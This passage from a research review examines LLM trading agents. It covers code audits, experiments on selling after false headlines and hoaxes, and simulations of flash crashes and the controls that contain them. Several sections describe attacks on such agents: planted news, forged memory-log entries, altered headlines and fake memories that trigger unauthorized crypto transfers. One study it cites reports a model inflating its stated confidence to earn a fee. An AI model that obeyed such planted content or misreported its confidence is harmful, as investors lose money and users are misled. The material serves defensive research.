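Neither story cites a primary record, so neither counts as evidence that AI agents have crashed a market. They may have spread because the mechanism is believable. Market makers' software did withdraw in 2010 and 2025, and forced liquidations can trigger more forced liquidations. An SEC report or a set of matching transactions would be a reason to reconsider.

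### Fifteen published designs

Because there are so few records of deployed agents, Wang and Saxena looked at published designs that developers can copy. Out of 127 papers, they kept 15 that described a working trading agent in enough detail to assess. Two human experts rated each design on four measures of how well it would cope with a market shock. The table shows how many designs received each rating.

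| Measure | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing signs of a crash early | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Reacting quickly to a shock | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Containing losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovering after a crash | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Eight of the 15 designs received no credit on any of the four measures. Partial credit often went to features that would help only a little in a crash. FinMem, for example, becomes more cautious only after it has lost money. ContestTrade runs several competing agents and gives less weight to those that do badly, which helps little if a crash hits all of them at once. TradingGroup lets the user set a stop-loss but cannot detect a shock.

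None of the papers describes a fast path around the language model. TradingAgents comes closest to having a separate safety check, with a risk team that can object to trades. But that team also consists of language models exchanging messages, so its objections are part of the same slow process. If the price is $100 when the system starts work and falls by $2 a minute, an order that takes four minutes to produce is based on a price of $100 when the market is at $92. A market order to sell would then fill at $92 or less, and a limit order to sell at $99 would not fill.

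A rating of no credit means that the paper does not describe a control, though a running version of the same design might have one. Companies that trade with LLM agents may also use private designs that are much better protected, or worse. The ratings therefore cover only what researchers have published and are weak evidence about the agents on Robinhood.

### What the released code contains

Seven of the 15 designs have usable public code. Wang and Saxena had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read each release three times without running it. They also ran automated searches of the code for key functions, such as sending orders and enforcing limits, and checked the relevant lines wherever the three readings disagreed.

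None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a loss limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the model writes a stop-loss figure into a report, but the code does not enforce it. FinAgent includes a stop-loss strategy that the main program never uses.

A system's code can also be less safe than its paper suggests. QuantAgent is one of only three designs with partial credit on all four measures, largely because its paper describes a risk-monitoring agent. The released code contains neither that agent nor the stop-loss described in the paper. FinMem's code includes a cautious mode, but it is not active.

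In some of the releases, false news could also do more than cause one bad trade. ContestTrade and FinRobot can run code that the language model has just written directly on the operator's machine, without isolating it from other files. If an attacker planted instructions in a news item and the model followed them, the attacker's code might run there too. This could expose passwords or let the attacker change the trading software.

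TradingAgents keeps a log of past decisions and lessons, which the model consults before making new decisions. Text planted in the agent's news feed could get the model to reproduce the marker that separates log entries, and so add a forged decision to the log. A false record that buying a certain token during a crash had worked well might then influence the agent's trades long after the planted text had disappeared from the feed. The audit identified these weaknesses from the code and does not show that anyone has exploited them.

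The audit's biggest limitation is that none of the seven releases contains code for sending orders to a broker. They are research prototypes that recommend trades or test strategies on past prices. It is not surprising that the researchers left out position limits, since there are no orders to block. Anyone who wants to use one of these systems with real money has to write the connection to a broker, and could add limits then.

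The audit can't show how many people do so. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but a star is a bookmark and doesn't mean that someone is trading with the software. Tools like Robinhood's make the connection easier for careful and careless developers alike. Someone who connects a prototype without adding limits would still have the protection of a separate account. A cap on each trade would add less protection, because many small orders can each pass it, as happened at Citigroup.

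The ratings of the papers involve more judgment than the findings about the code. A language model that rated the papers separately disagreed with the human experts on 53 percent of the individual ratings, although Wang and Saxena describe their scoring rules as leaving no room for subjective judgment. They conclude that detailed scoring still needs human experts. Some categories may also be hard to apply consistently, in which case another pair of experts might produce somewhat different totals.

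Claude had the experts' ratings of the papers while it examined the code, which could have influenced its ratings of the code. It did not simply repeat the experts' ratings, since the two sets match in only 39 of 63 cases. The code scored better than the paper in 21 of the other 24. In ten of those 21, it did so because it had no way to place orders, which makes a prototype safer but does not improve its trading decisions.

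Anyone can check the more specific findings, such as a stop-loss that the program never uses, by reading the code, without relying on an expert's rating. Most of the 15 papers used versions of GPT-4, but several of the releases now support much newer models, and TradingAgents uses GPT-6 Sol by default. A better model may improve the agent's decisions, but it does not add the missing limits to the code around it.

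## Tests of how language models trade on bad news and falling prices

None of the released code enforces a limit outside the language model, so only the model's own decisions limit its trading. Researchers can test these decisions without a crash by showing a model a snapshot of a market, changing one detail, such as a headline, and comparing its orders before and after the change. This can isolate what caused a sale, which a record of trades usually cannot. However, the model sees only what the researchers include, and its orders never reach a real market.

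### One headline and 300 shares

Wang and Saxena tested three models in this way: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil. It received the recent minute-by-minute prices, the average price it had paid and its profit or loss. It then had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold, and specify the number of shares.

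Half of the snapshots also contained an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company over accounting irregularities. The price change over the previous five minutes took one of nine values, from a 6 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. In some snapshots the model had just bought the shares, and in others it already had a 3 percent loss on them. These combinations produced 108 snapshots across the three stocks. Each model answered each snapshot three times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

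When the report was present, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. The sales covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The models hardly ever sold a smaller amount, such as 100 shares, and waited for more news, as a person unsure whether the report was true might have done.

Other bad news had a similar effect. The researchers replaced the SEC report with a cut in the company's profit forecast or the resignation of its chief executive, and tried two prompts. In each combination, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

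### When only the price falls

The models differed much more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, including in eight of nine answers after a 6 percent fall. Gemini also sold in that situation, in up to three of nine answers. But if it had just bought the shares, it bought more in up to six of nine.

DeepSeek's and Gemini's decisions therefore depended partly on what they had paid. The purchase price doesn't change what a share is worth, although it can matter to a borrower close to liquidation.

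The snapshots did not include an order book, so the models had no information about how many buyers remained. A 6 percent fall is also small compared with the incidents that regulators and exchanges have described. The answers show how the models react to a falling price, but not whether they would detect that liquidity had disappeared.

In a longer test that includes a real crash, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), agents traded 56 large US stocks through past markets, making a decision after every fifth trading day. Wang appears to be the co-author of Wang and Saxena, so this is not an independent check on their work. Between 19 February and 23 March 2020, a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost about a third of its value. The agents lost less, 16.6 percent on average, because they cut their stock holdings from 90 percent of their money to 11 percent by the market's low.

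Selling halved the agents' loss but left them with few shares when the rebound began. Agents that saw no headlines did about the same, losing 15.9 percent, so the agents probably sold in response to falling prices and other market data. The models' training data extend beyond 2020, so they may include how the crash unfolded. The simulator filled orders at the next day's opening price with a modest charge for trading costs, whereas a real seller in a thin market might have received far less.

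### Four hoaxes replayed

Wang and Saxena also showed the three models four false stories that had moved real share prices. One was the fake Emulex press release of 2000, with the test company's name in place of Emulex. Another came from April 2013, when hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*). The other two were a fake 2022 tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon.

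The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model sold. The AP row is for a version of the tweet that referred to "the President" without naming Barack Obama.

| Story | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Emulex press release | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hacked AP tweet, President not named | under 4 | 99 | 96 |
| Pentagon explosion | under 4 | 99 | 90 |
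| Eli Lilly tweet | 0 | 25 | 97 |

Luna held its shares in 318 of its 324 answers to the AP and Pentagon stories. In 307 of those answers, it said the news needed confirmation. This is the most encouraging result in the experiment, because waiting a few minutes would have exposed both hoaxes.

But Luna was not consistently careful. It sold every time on the Emulex release and usually sold on the SEC report, which had no source. It may have treated an explosion in Washington as something other news outlets would quickly confirm or deny, and company news as something to act on immediately, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. Asking for confirmation would help only if the surrounding software could look for it and then query the model again.

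### Remembering a hoax or judging it

Gemini sold in 28 percent of answers when the AP tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, and in 96 percent when the researchers changed his name to "the President".

The claim was equally doubtful in both versions. Of the 116 replies in which Gemini did not sell on the original tweet, 98 mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. Gemini seems to have recognized a famous event from its training data instead of judging whether the report was believable. That would not protect it against a newly invented story, so a test that uses only famous hoaxes can make a model look much safer than it is.

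Memory can also distort tests on past prices. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) gave Luna only a company's ticker symbol and the date of an earnings announcement. Luna correctly predicted the direction of the share's move for 59.2 percent of announcements from before its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. For later announcements, its accuracy was 53.3 percent, close to guessing.

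When an agent based on Gemini knew the company's name, it earned an average of 0.33 percent on each announcement from before its cutoff and lost 0.26 percent on each later one. With names and dates hidden, it earned almost nothing on the earlier announcements. A developer who tested the agent only on the earlier announcements, with names showing, could easily mistake its memory for trading skill.

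Hiding names only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognize a famous crash from the price movements alone. The safest test uses events from after the model's training cutoff, but few of those will be crashes.

### The effect of prompts and sample size

Different instructions can change these results. Wang and Saxena described five kinds of investor to the models, including a buy-and-hold saver and a day trader. Averaged over the five descriptions, DeepSeek's sales after the SEC report fell from 100 to 67 percent and Luna's from 77 to 53 percent, because the models kept their shares when the prompt described a buy-and-hold or value investor. But describing a momentum trader, who follows recent price moves, created a new problem because it led Luna to sell on price alone, which it had never done before.

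Splitting a decision into steps can have an even larger effect. Wang tested Gemini twice on the same 409 cases in which a large US stock had fallen by at least 3 percent on bad news. In the first test, Gemini described the news, judged its effect on long-term earnings, estimated how large a fall the news justified and then decided. It bought 96 percent of the stocks. In the second, it decided in a single step and sold short 42 percent of them, betting on a further fall.

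Models follow some instructions reliably. When Wang told Luna to keep 30 percent of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. A clear rule about how much to hold may be easier to follow than a general request to be careful, but it is still an instruction that the model could fail to follow, not a hard limit.

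The results for headlines also depend on the setting. In the same study, Luna and Gemini could hold up to ten stocks and saw several real headlines about each company, along with many price indicators. They sold 31.4 percent of the holdings that had recent bad news. When the researcher hid the headlines, the models sold 31.2 percent of such holdings, so the price data prompted the sales.

These are two of the models that sold readily on the SEC report. The difference has several possible explanations. An accounting investigation is more alarming than typical bad news, and a model reviewing a whole portfolio may give one story less weight. The agents in the longer test also made decisions only about once a week, by which time the price had usually reacted. Not every LLM agent should be expected to sell everything whenever it reads bad news.

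Small samples add more uncertainty. For each combination of price change, headline and position, Wang and Saxena collected only nine answers from each model, three for each stock. If a model sold in three of nine answers, its true selling rate could plausibly be between about 7 and 70 percent. The totals for the SEC report are much more reliable because they combine 162 answers. The rates for price falls without a headline are the least reliable in the experiment, and they matter a great deal when researchers use them to simulate hundreds of agents.

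All three models also have newer rivals. Robinhood's demonstration in September offered GPT-6 models, which none of these experiments covers.

### False or altered inputs

*Fake News, Real Crashes* tested many more stories, but mainly on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model. The agent made about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. False financial news changed its order 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for text containing new instructions. The agent gave the same order all 150 times it was asked the same question without added text, so the changes were not just random.

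A safety test that checks only whether an agent resists hostile instructions would therefore miss the larger weakness. Because the agent's job is to act on news, it can act on a false story without breaking any of its rules.

How the story was presented mattered more than what it claimed. In a small test on one stock, the researchers removed the details that made a false story sound authoritative, without changing its claim. The original story had changed every decision the agent made, but the edited one changed none. This suggests that the agent was responding to the style of breaking news, which is very easy to imitate.

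A false report of an SEC investigation changed only 29 percent of decisions in this study, far below the sale rates in the 108-snapshot test. The agent usually owned no shares at the time, and bad news often didn't change an existing plan to do nothing, so the figure is not evidence that the agent doubted the report.

More capable models were not reliably safer. On five of the most effective false news items, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65 percent of the time, GPT-4o 44 percent and GPT-5 45 percent. False stories that the researchers had labelled as adversarial changed none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, but the same stories changed 46 percent of them when they looked like ordinary news, as false stories do outside a test.

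In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) found similar weaknesses by a different method. They altered headlines in ways that people would not see but a language model would read, and tested nine models in a system that combined news with a price forecast. According to Wang and Saxena, one day of altered headlines lowered the annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

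In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran trading agents on past US stock prices and interfered with their market information, strategy, records of holdings and execution of orders. Small changes to just one of these could lead an agent to put nearly all its money into a few stocks or take on far more risk than intended, which caused large losses.

Using several agents does not necessarily solve the problem. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) compared four ways of passing information between analysts, traders and risk managers, and concluded that none was inherently robust. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) found that a well-chosen arrangement of agents could reduce the effect of misleading social-media posts.

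These findings are compatible, because an arrangement of agents can help without making the system safe. False news changed 9 percent of decisions when Wang and Saxena had several analyst agents report to one decision-maker, and 74 percent when the agents debated one another. The test covered only eight stocks, but it gives reason to doubt that debate filters out false information.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) examined crypto agents whose stored history an attacker had altered. Its benchmark contains more than 150 tasks, such as trading and transferring tokens, and more than 500 attack cases, according to the survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025). Altered memories misled agents more often than planted instructions did, and defenses against planted instructions did little to stop them. The paper also showed that a widely used crypto agent framework could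 make transfers its owner had not authorized. Blockchain transfers are normally final, so finding the false memory later would not bring the money back.

### Whether selling on bad news is a mistake

An agent that sells on a false story may still have made a sensible decision, even if the story seemed unlikely at the time, because it has to act before anyone knows whether the story is true.

Suppose an agent reads a report that the SEC is investigating a company. If the report is true, the share loses 6.5 percent of its value, the typical figure that *Fake News, Real Crashes* takes from earlier research. If it is false, the price returns to normal. When the agent can still sell at 1 percent below the original price, selling is better on average if the report has more than about a 15 percent chance of being true (1 ÷ 6.5). If the price has already fallen by 5 percent, that threshold rises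 to about 77 percent. In a thin order book, where selling might cost 10 percent, the agent should hold even if it is certain that the report is true.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold on the SEC report in every snapshot, whether the price had just risen or fallen by 6 percent. Making the same decision at every price is hard to defend, because after a 6 percent fall the price might already reflect most of the damage from a genuine investigation. The snapshots did not show whether the fall came before or after the report, which a careful trader would want to know.

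Wang measured how ten large US stocks moved after news in 2026. An hour after a headline, the average remaining move was indistinguishable from zero after trading costs. An agent that takes several minutes to decide may therefore sell after most of the fall has happened.

Holding shares after bad news did not cost investors much in the past data. In Wang's longer test, holdings with bad news beat the S&P 500 fund by an average of 1.09 percent over the next 20 trading days. This comparison makes holding look slightly better than it was, because the 56 companies were chosen from today's largest, which tended to beat the index anyway.

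The study of 409 bad-news falls compared each share with the average of the 56 companies. Wang found that buying after every fall beat that average by 0.94 percent over 20 trading days. Most of the gain came from 2020, and buying after falls from July 2026 onwards lost slightly. Results also varied widely. Within 20 trading days, 47 percent of the shares regained at least half of the day's fall, and 31 percent closed at least once 10 percent or more below the opening price on the day after the fall.

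So there is little evidence that selling large US stocks on genuine bad news helped or did much harm. The results are even weaker evidence about smaller or failing companies, because all 56 companies were large and survived. If a company had later collapsed, its shareholders would have been better off selling on the bad news than holding.

The models' habit of selling everything is easier to criticize than their decision to sell. Selling part of a position would limit the loss if the report is true and keep some shares if it is false. It would also push the price down less when many agents read the same report.

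### Confidence in a broken market

The main worry is that an agent will trade confidently when its data are wrong or the market is unlike anything it has seen. There is little direct evidence on this, and none of these experiments compares a model's stated confidence before and after its price data become stale, contradictory or unusually extreme.

The 409 falls in share prices after bad news are the closest test, because each agent had to estimate the chance that the share would drop by a further 10 percent. A simple way to judge these estimates is to pair a share that did fall further with one that did not, and check how often the agent gave the first a higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time, and choosing the share with the larger initial fall would be right 56 percent of the time. With company names hidden, the best agent was right 58 percent of the time.

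Including names raised the best result to 63 percent overall and to 73 percent for the 2020 crash, probably because the model's training data covered what had happened. The agents' warnings therefore gave very little information about unfamiliar events beyond the size of the fall.

This measures whether an agent can rank risks, but not whether it is overconfident. An agent that gave a 90 percent chance of falling further to every share that did, and an 80 percent chance to all the others, would rank them perfectly even though its estimates were far too high. Gemini's other answers do suggest a problem. When it knew the company, it judged 368 of 385 falls to be larger than the news justified. Calling almost every fall an overreaction doesn't help in deciding which shares to buy.

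Wang fitted a conventional statistical model to two of the three market periods and tested it on the third. It ranked the shares correctly only 45 percent of the time, worse than guessing, because the warning signs from one period did not work in another. Conventional models, like LLM agents, may be unprepared for a new kind of crash.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* tested contradictory data with one false item whose technical indicators conflicted with the correct ones elsewhere in the prompt. The item never changed GPT-4o's decision, but it changed GPT-5's in 60 percent of cases. The test used only five stocks and recorded the models' orders without asking for their confidence, but it shows that a newer model can be worse at detecting a contradiction.

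A model might not report its confidence honestly. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a language model its true chance of getting each task right and let it choose what confidence to report to a user, who then decided whether to hand over the task. The model earned a fee if the user handed it over. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low. This result is a reason not to base an agent's trading limits on its stated confidence, although the experiment did not involve trading and a trading agent may have no such fee to earn.

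Other studies infer confidence from behavior. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that GPT-5, Grok-4 and two other large models earned about 30 percent on average when they could invest all their money, but their portfolios at some point fell about 12 percent from their peak. The study calls this "aggressive, high-confidence trading", but a model could take the same risks because its prompt allowed it to, without being especially confident.

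*LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that agents did worse when researchers carried out their decisions late, so the decisions depended on current conditions. This result doesn't show whether an agent would notice that the prices it was reading were out of date.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show a model three versions of the same falling market, each with the order book: one with a current price, one with a price from ten minutes earlier, and one with two prices that disagree. They could then ask the model for an order and for the chance that it would trade within 1 percent of the quoted price. A model that accounted for data quality would be less certain when the price was old or the prices disagreed, and would trade less or request a new quote.

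## Simulated markets with many AI agents

One language model selling 300 shares after a bad headline does little harm, but hundreds of agents doing the same within a few minutes could be dangerous. Researchers cannot safely test this on a real exchange. Xia and colleagues call the lack of research on agents' combined effect on a market a critical gap, and recommend running simulations before such agents are deployed.

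### A market with one share

Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock, second by second. The stock is always worth $100 a share, so any price below that is a mispricing. The price moves in proportion to the difference between buying and selling, plus a little random noise. At first, each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers it by 12 cents. They let this price impact rise fivefold after a volatile minute, because liquidity thinned in the same way in 2010.

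Value traders, who know what the share is worth, push the price back towards $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above.

Each LLM agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents takes to make one. The simulation staggers the agents' decisions across that period. In most runs, it draws each decision at random, using the rates at which Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini bought and sold in the earlier tests, instead of calling a language model. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order.

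One of three shocks begins ten minutes into the hour. The first is a false report of an SEC investigation, which reaches 14 of 15 agents and barely moves the price by itself. The second is a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The third, modeled on the 2010 crash, sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5 percent.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, explains much of what happens. Steady selling lowers the price until the value traders buy as fast as others sell. The smaller program sells 200 shares a second, and the value traders buy that many when the price is $2.50 below $100 (80 × 2.5 = 200).

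| Seller | Shares sold | Time taken | Shares per second | Estimated fall | Average fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6 percent |
| Larger program | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2 percent |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6 percent |

The 400 agents sell fewer shares than the smaller program but cause a fall almost four times as deep, because they sell more than twice as fast. The estimate for the agents is too low because it assumes steady selling and constant liquidity, whereas in the simulation some of their orders arrive close together and each one moves the price further as volatility rises.

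### How many agents cause a crash

After the false headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs, 150 did so in 30 percent, and 200 in 92 percent. The rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents used.

In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The agents sold 63 percent of their investors' shares for at least 5 percent less than the shares were worth. Across the runs with 400 agents, the investors ended up 5.2 percent worse off than if they had held their shares. Someone who bet on a price fall before planting the story could profit from these sales.

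The other two shocks do more harm when the agents use a model that sells as prices fall. The smaller program caused a flash crash in 94 percent of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents and in none without them. The fall caused by the larger program grew from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents and to 23.7 percent with 800. Gemini agents made the fall only slightly worse because they also bought some of the falling shares. Luna agents had no effect because Luna never traded on price alone.

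When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the crash deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent, because they sold sooner and gave the value traders less time to absorb each wave of selling. Cutting the model's response time without adding other controls could therefore make a crash worse.

The selling rates for falling prices came from very few answers, so Wang and Saxena resampled those answers 30 times to see how much the results changed. The 17.3 percent fall stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent in most of the resamples, but the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller program into a flash crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The simulation is therefore very weak evidence of how Gemini agents would respond to that shock.

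### Which controls prevented the crashes

Wang and Saxena then gave the agents three controls, separately and together. The fast path freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. Source corroboration prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. They also tested a version of the pause that US exchanges use for individual stocks. The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

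| Control | False headline | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Fast path | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Source corroboration | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| All three | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| US exchange pause only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

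The fast path was the most useful single control because it worked whatever caused the fall. After the headline, the first few sales triggered it, and it froze the rest. The hard limits worked less well in this case because many agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6 percent of those runs still crashed.

Source corroboration completely stopped the false headline but had no effect on the sell programs, because the agents were reacting to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of the headline runs. A real check could fail this way if a second news outlet copied the first.

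The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The pause depends on how far the price is from its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold gradually enough for that average to fall too. The larger program triggered pauses, but the agents still made the crash deeper. These results cover only one simplified version of the rule and one simulated share.

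The table's results also depend on every agent having the control being tested. Real agents come from many developers, so brokers or regulators would probably have to impose a control for every agent to have it.

### Halting an agent instead of selling its shares

The hard limits stop an agent from trading but leave it holding its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3 percent loss. The price fell by more than half in 400 of the 450 runs with this stop-loss.

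The price rule explains why the fall was so large. Suppose all 400 agents bought at $100 and have a stop-loss at $97. Once the price reaches $97, they sell 120,000 shares almost at once. Even at the calm-market rate of $0.0004 per share sold, this lowers the price by $48. If the agents bought at different prices, the first sales trigger other stop-loss orders, which then trigger more.

The 50 runs without a collapse were probably those in which Luna agents faced the smaller program. That program lowers the price by only 2.6 percent, too little to trigger the stop-loss, and Luna does not sell on price alone.

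With the fast path added, all 150 runs against the larger program still collapsed, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze. A developer who adds both controls therefore has to decide which one takes priority.

A fall of more than half is probably exaggerated, since bargain hunters would rush to buy a $100 share at $50. But the underlying problem is plausible, because customers' stop-loss orders also added to the selling in 2010.

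Halting looks especially good in this simulation because the price always returns to the share's true value. In a separate test, that value permanently dropped by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their investors ended up 4 to 6 percentage points behind those who had kept their shares. With the fast path and hard limits, the price settled close to the new value. Investors still took the 8 percent loss, but the controls prevented the extra loss from selling too low.

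If a company kept losing value for weeks, an agent that stopped trading after a 3 percent loss might hold its shares all the way down, so somebody would have to review the position after the halt. If the agent had borrowed money, the lender could sell the shares even after the agent stopped trading. The simulated investors had no loans, so the result offers little reassurance about crypto agents that trade with borrowed money.

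### The cost of false halts

The fast path sometimes freezes orders when nothing is wrong. It reacts when the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its usual one-minute movement, which is roughly 15 to 25 cents, judging by the simulation's noise setting. A single agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents, so two sales within a minute could trigger a freeze.

In an hour without a shock, the fast path halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents would be frozen for about 24 minutes of every calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 halts. The higher threshold, combined with the hard limits, still kept each crash within 1.5 percentage points of the depth it reached without agents.

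With a sensitive fast path, an attacker in this thin market could also sell about 600 shares, worth $60,000, to freeze every agent for ten minutes, then buy the shares back. The attacker in the simulation only posts a headline and never tries this. A higher threshold would make the attack more expensive, and the price of a real share with a deep order book would be harder to move.

### Different clocks, models and instructions

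The agents in the main simulation are unusually alike, so Wang and Saxena changed one feature at a time. The table shows the percentage of headline runs that ended in a flash crash. The decisions are DeepSeek's, except where the agents used three models.

| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 100 |
| Each agent decides on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0 | 13 |
| Equal mix of Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini | 92 | 100 |
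| Five descriptions of the investor | 4 | 100 |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0 | 100 |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0 | 100 |
| Price impact does not rise with volatility | 0 | 100 |

The first change, giving agents different clocks, matters most for real markets, where agents are unlikely to share a 240-second cycle. It spread the selling over a longer period, so 400 agents rarely caused a crash, but 600 agents still caused one in 97 percent of runs.

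Mixing models barely helped after the headline because all three usually sold. It did help when prices fell without news, because Luna held its shares. With the larger program, prices fell 12.8 percent when the agents were mixed and 17.3 percent when all of them followed DeepSeek.

Giving the agents different instructions could also make the market less stable, because the momentum-trader prompt led Luna to sell on price alone. When a fifth of the agents had that prompt, 400 Luna agents turned the smaller sell program into a flash crash in every run.

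The last row shows that the result for 200 agents depends on liquidity thinning. By the earlier calculation, their steady selling lowers the price by only about $2.90, so the simulated drop reaches 5 percent only because each order's impact grows. For 400 agents, the same calculation gives a drop of $5.83, which helps explain why they still caused a crash when the price impact stayed constant.

Splitting each sale into four orders over one cycle prevented crashes with 200 agents, but not with 400 or more. When that many agents are selling, splitting orders only delays a crash.

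Wang and Saxena also replaced Luna's stored decisions with live calls to the model during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, just as it had with the stored decisions. The stored decisions are therefore less likely to be the cause of the crashes, although the live agents still traded in the same simplified market.

Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run, a number Wang and Saxena compare with about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts. However, each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock. If the average real agent held $3,000 of it, the same selling would take about 15,000 agents, or a tenth of those accounts. Without figures for real agents' holdings, nobody can tell how close the real market is to such a crash.

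### What the simulated market leaves out

The value traders represent several kinds of real trader. They know exactly what the share is worth, never run out of money and never stop buying. Real market makers know less and can withdraw, as many did in the 2010 flash crash. The simulation represents this withdrawal by letting price impact rise fivefold. But almost all the buy orders for the main share-index future disappeared during the 2010 crash, so a real crash could be worse than the simulated one.

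A halt might also work differently in a real market. The simulated agents were mostly sellers, so freezing them removed selling while the value traders kept buying. If market makers' software used the same fast path, a halt would remove buyers too, as their own pauses did in 2010.

Other omissions make the simulation too pessimistic. Real buyers may move faster when they see a bargain, especially if they realize a headline is false. Arbitrage traders can also support a falling share's price, although their trades helped to spread the 2010 crash. A simulation with one share can't show which effect would be stronger.

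Many agents hold shares in several companies, so one that sells after bad news might buy a competitor's shares with the money. It might also sell everything it owns if it decides the whole market is in danger. Wang and Saxena say their agent numbers apply to a thinly traded share, and suggest fitting a more detailed simulator to a real share's order book. The exact numbers are much less reliable than the finding that agents selling their whole positions at the same time can overwhelm buyers.

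### Markets where LLM agents know the value

Wang and Saxena's agents see recent prices and perhaps a headline, but not the share's true value. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that LLM agents with an estimate of that value can make a market more stable. In their simulation, the true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 and later falls to $90. LLM agents trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random.

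The more LLM agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When LLM agents made all the trades, the average gap was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. The model that placed the largest orders when the price was wrong produced the smallest gap. Agents that act alike can therefore be useful if the information they share is accurate.

The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in each round. Each comment contained a claim that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. If the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100, the agents should buy. But the comments imply a value of only about $92 to $96, so the agents sell.

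With only LLM agents in the market, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models by the study's measures, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time. When the comments were mixed and did not attack the estimate, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

This supports Wang and Saxena's finding that shared false information can turn many agents into a source of instability. However, the comments also told the agents what to do, so they may have been following instructions rather than being fooled. Each condition had only three runs. The market also had no other traders who knew the value, so nobody corrected the LLM agents when they were wrong.

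Ross and colleagues also explain why adding more agents may not cancel out their mistakes. They separate the part of each agent's trade that responds to the gap between price and value from everything else. If this remainder has a variance of σ² for each agent, and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In a test of seven models, the variance for one model was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging 100 independent models would reduce the variance to about 0.0002. With this much correlation, it would stay just above 0.010, so adding models could remove only about half of a single model's variance.

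More capable models were more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Using several companies' models might therefore offer less protection than it seems. The evidence is limited because the seven models form only 21 pairs. Each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is.

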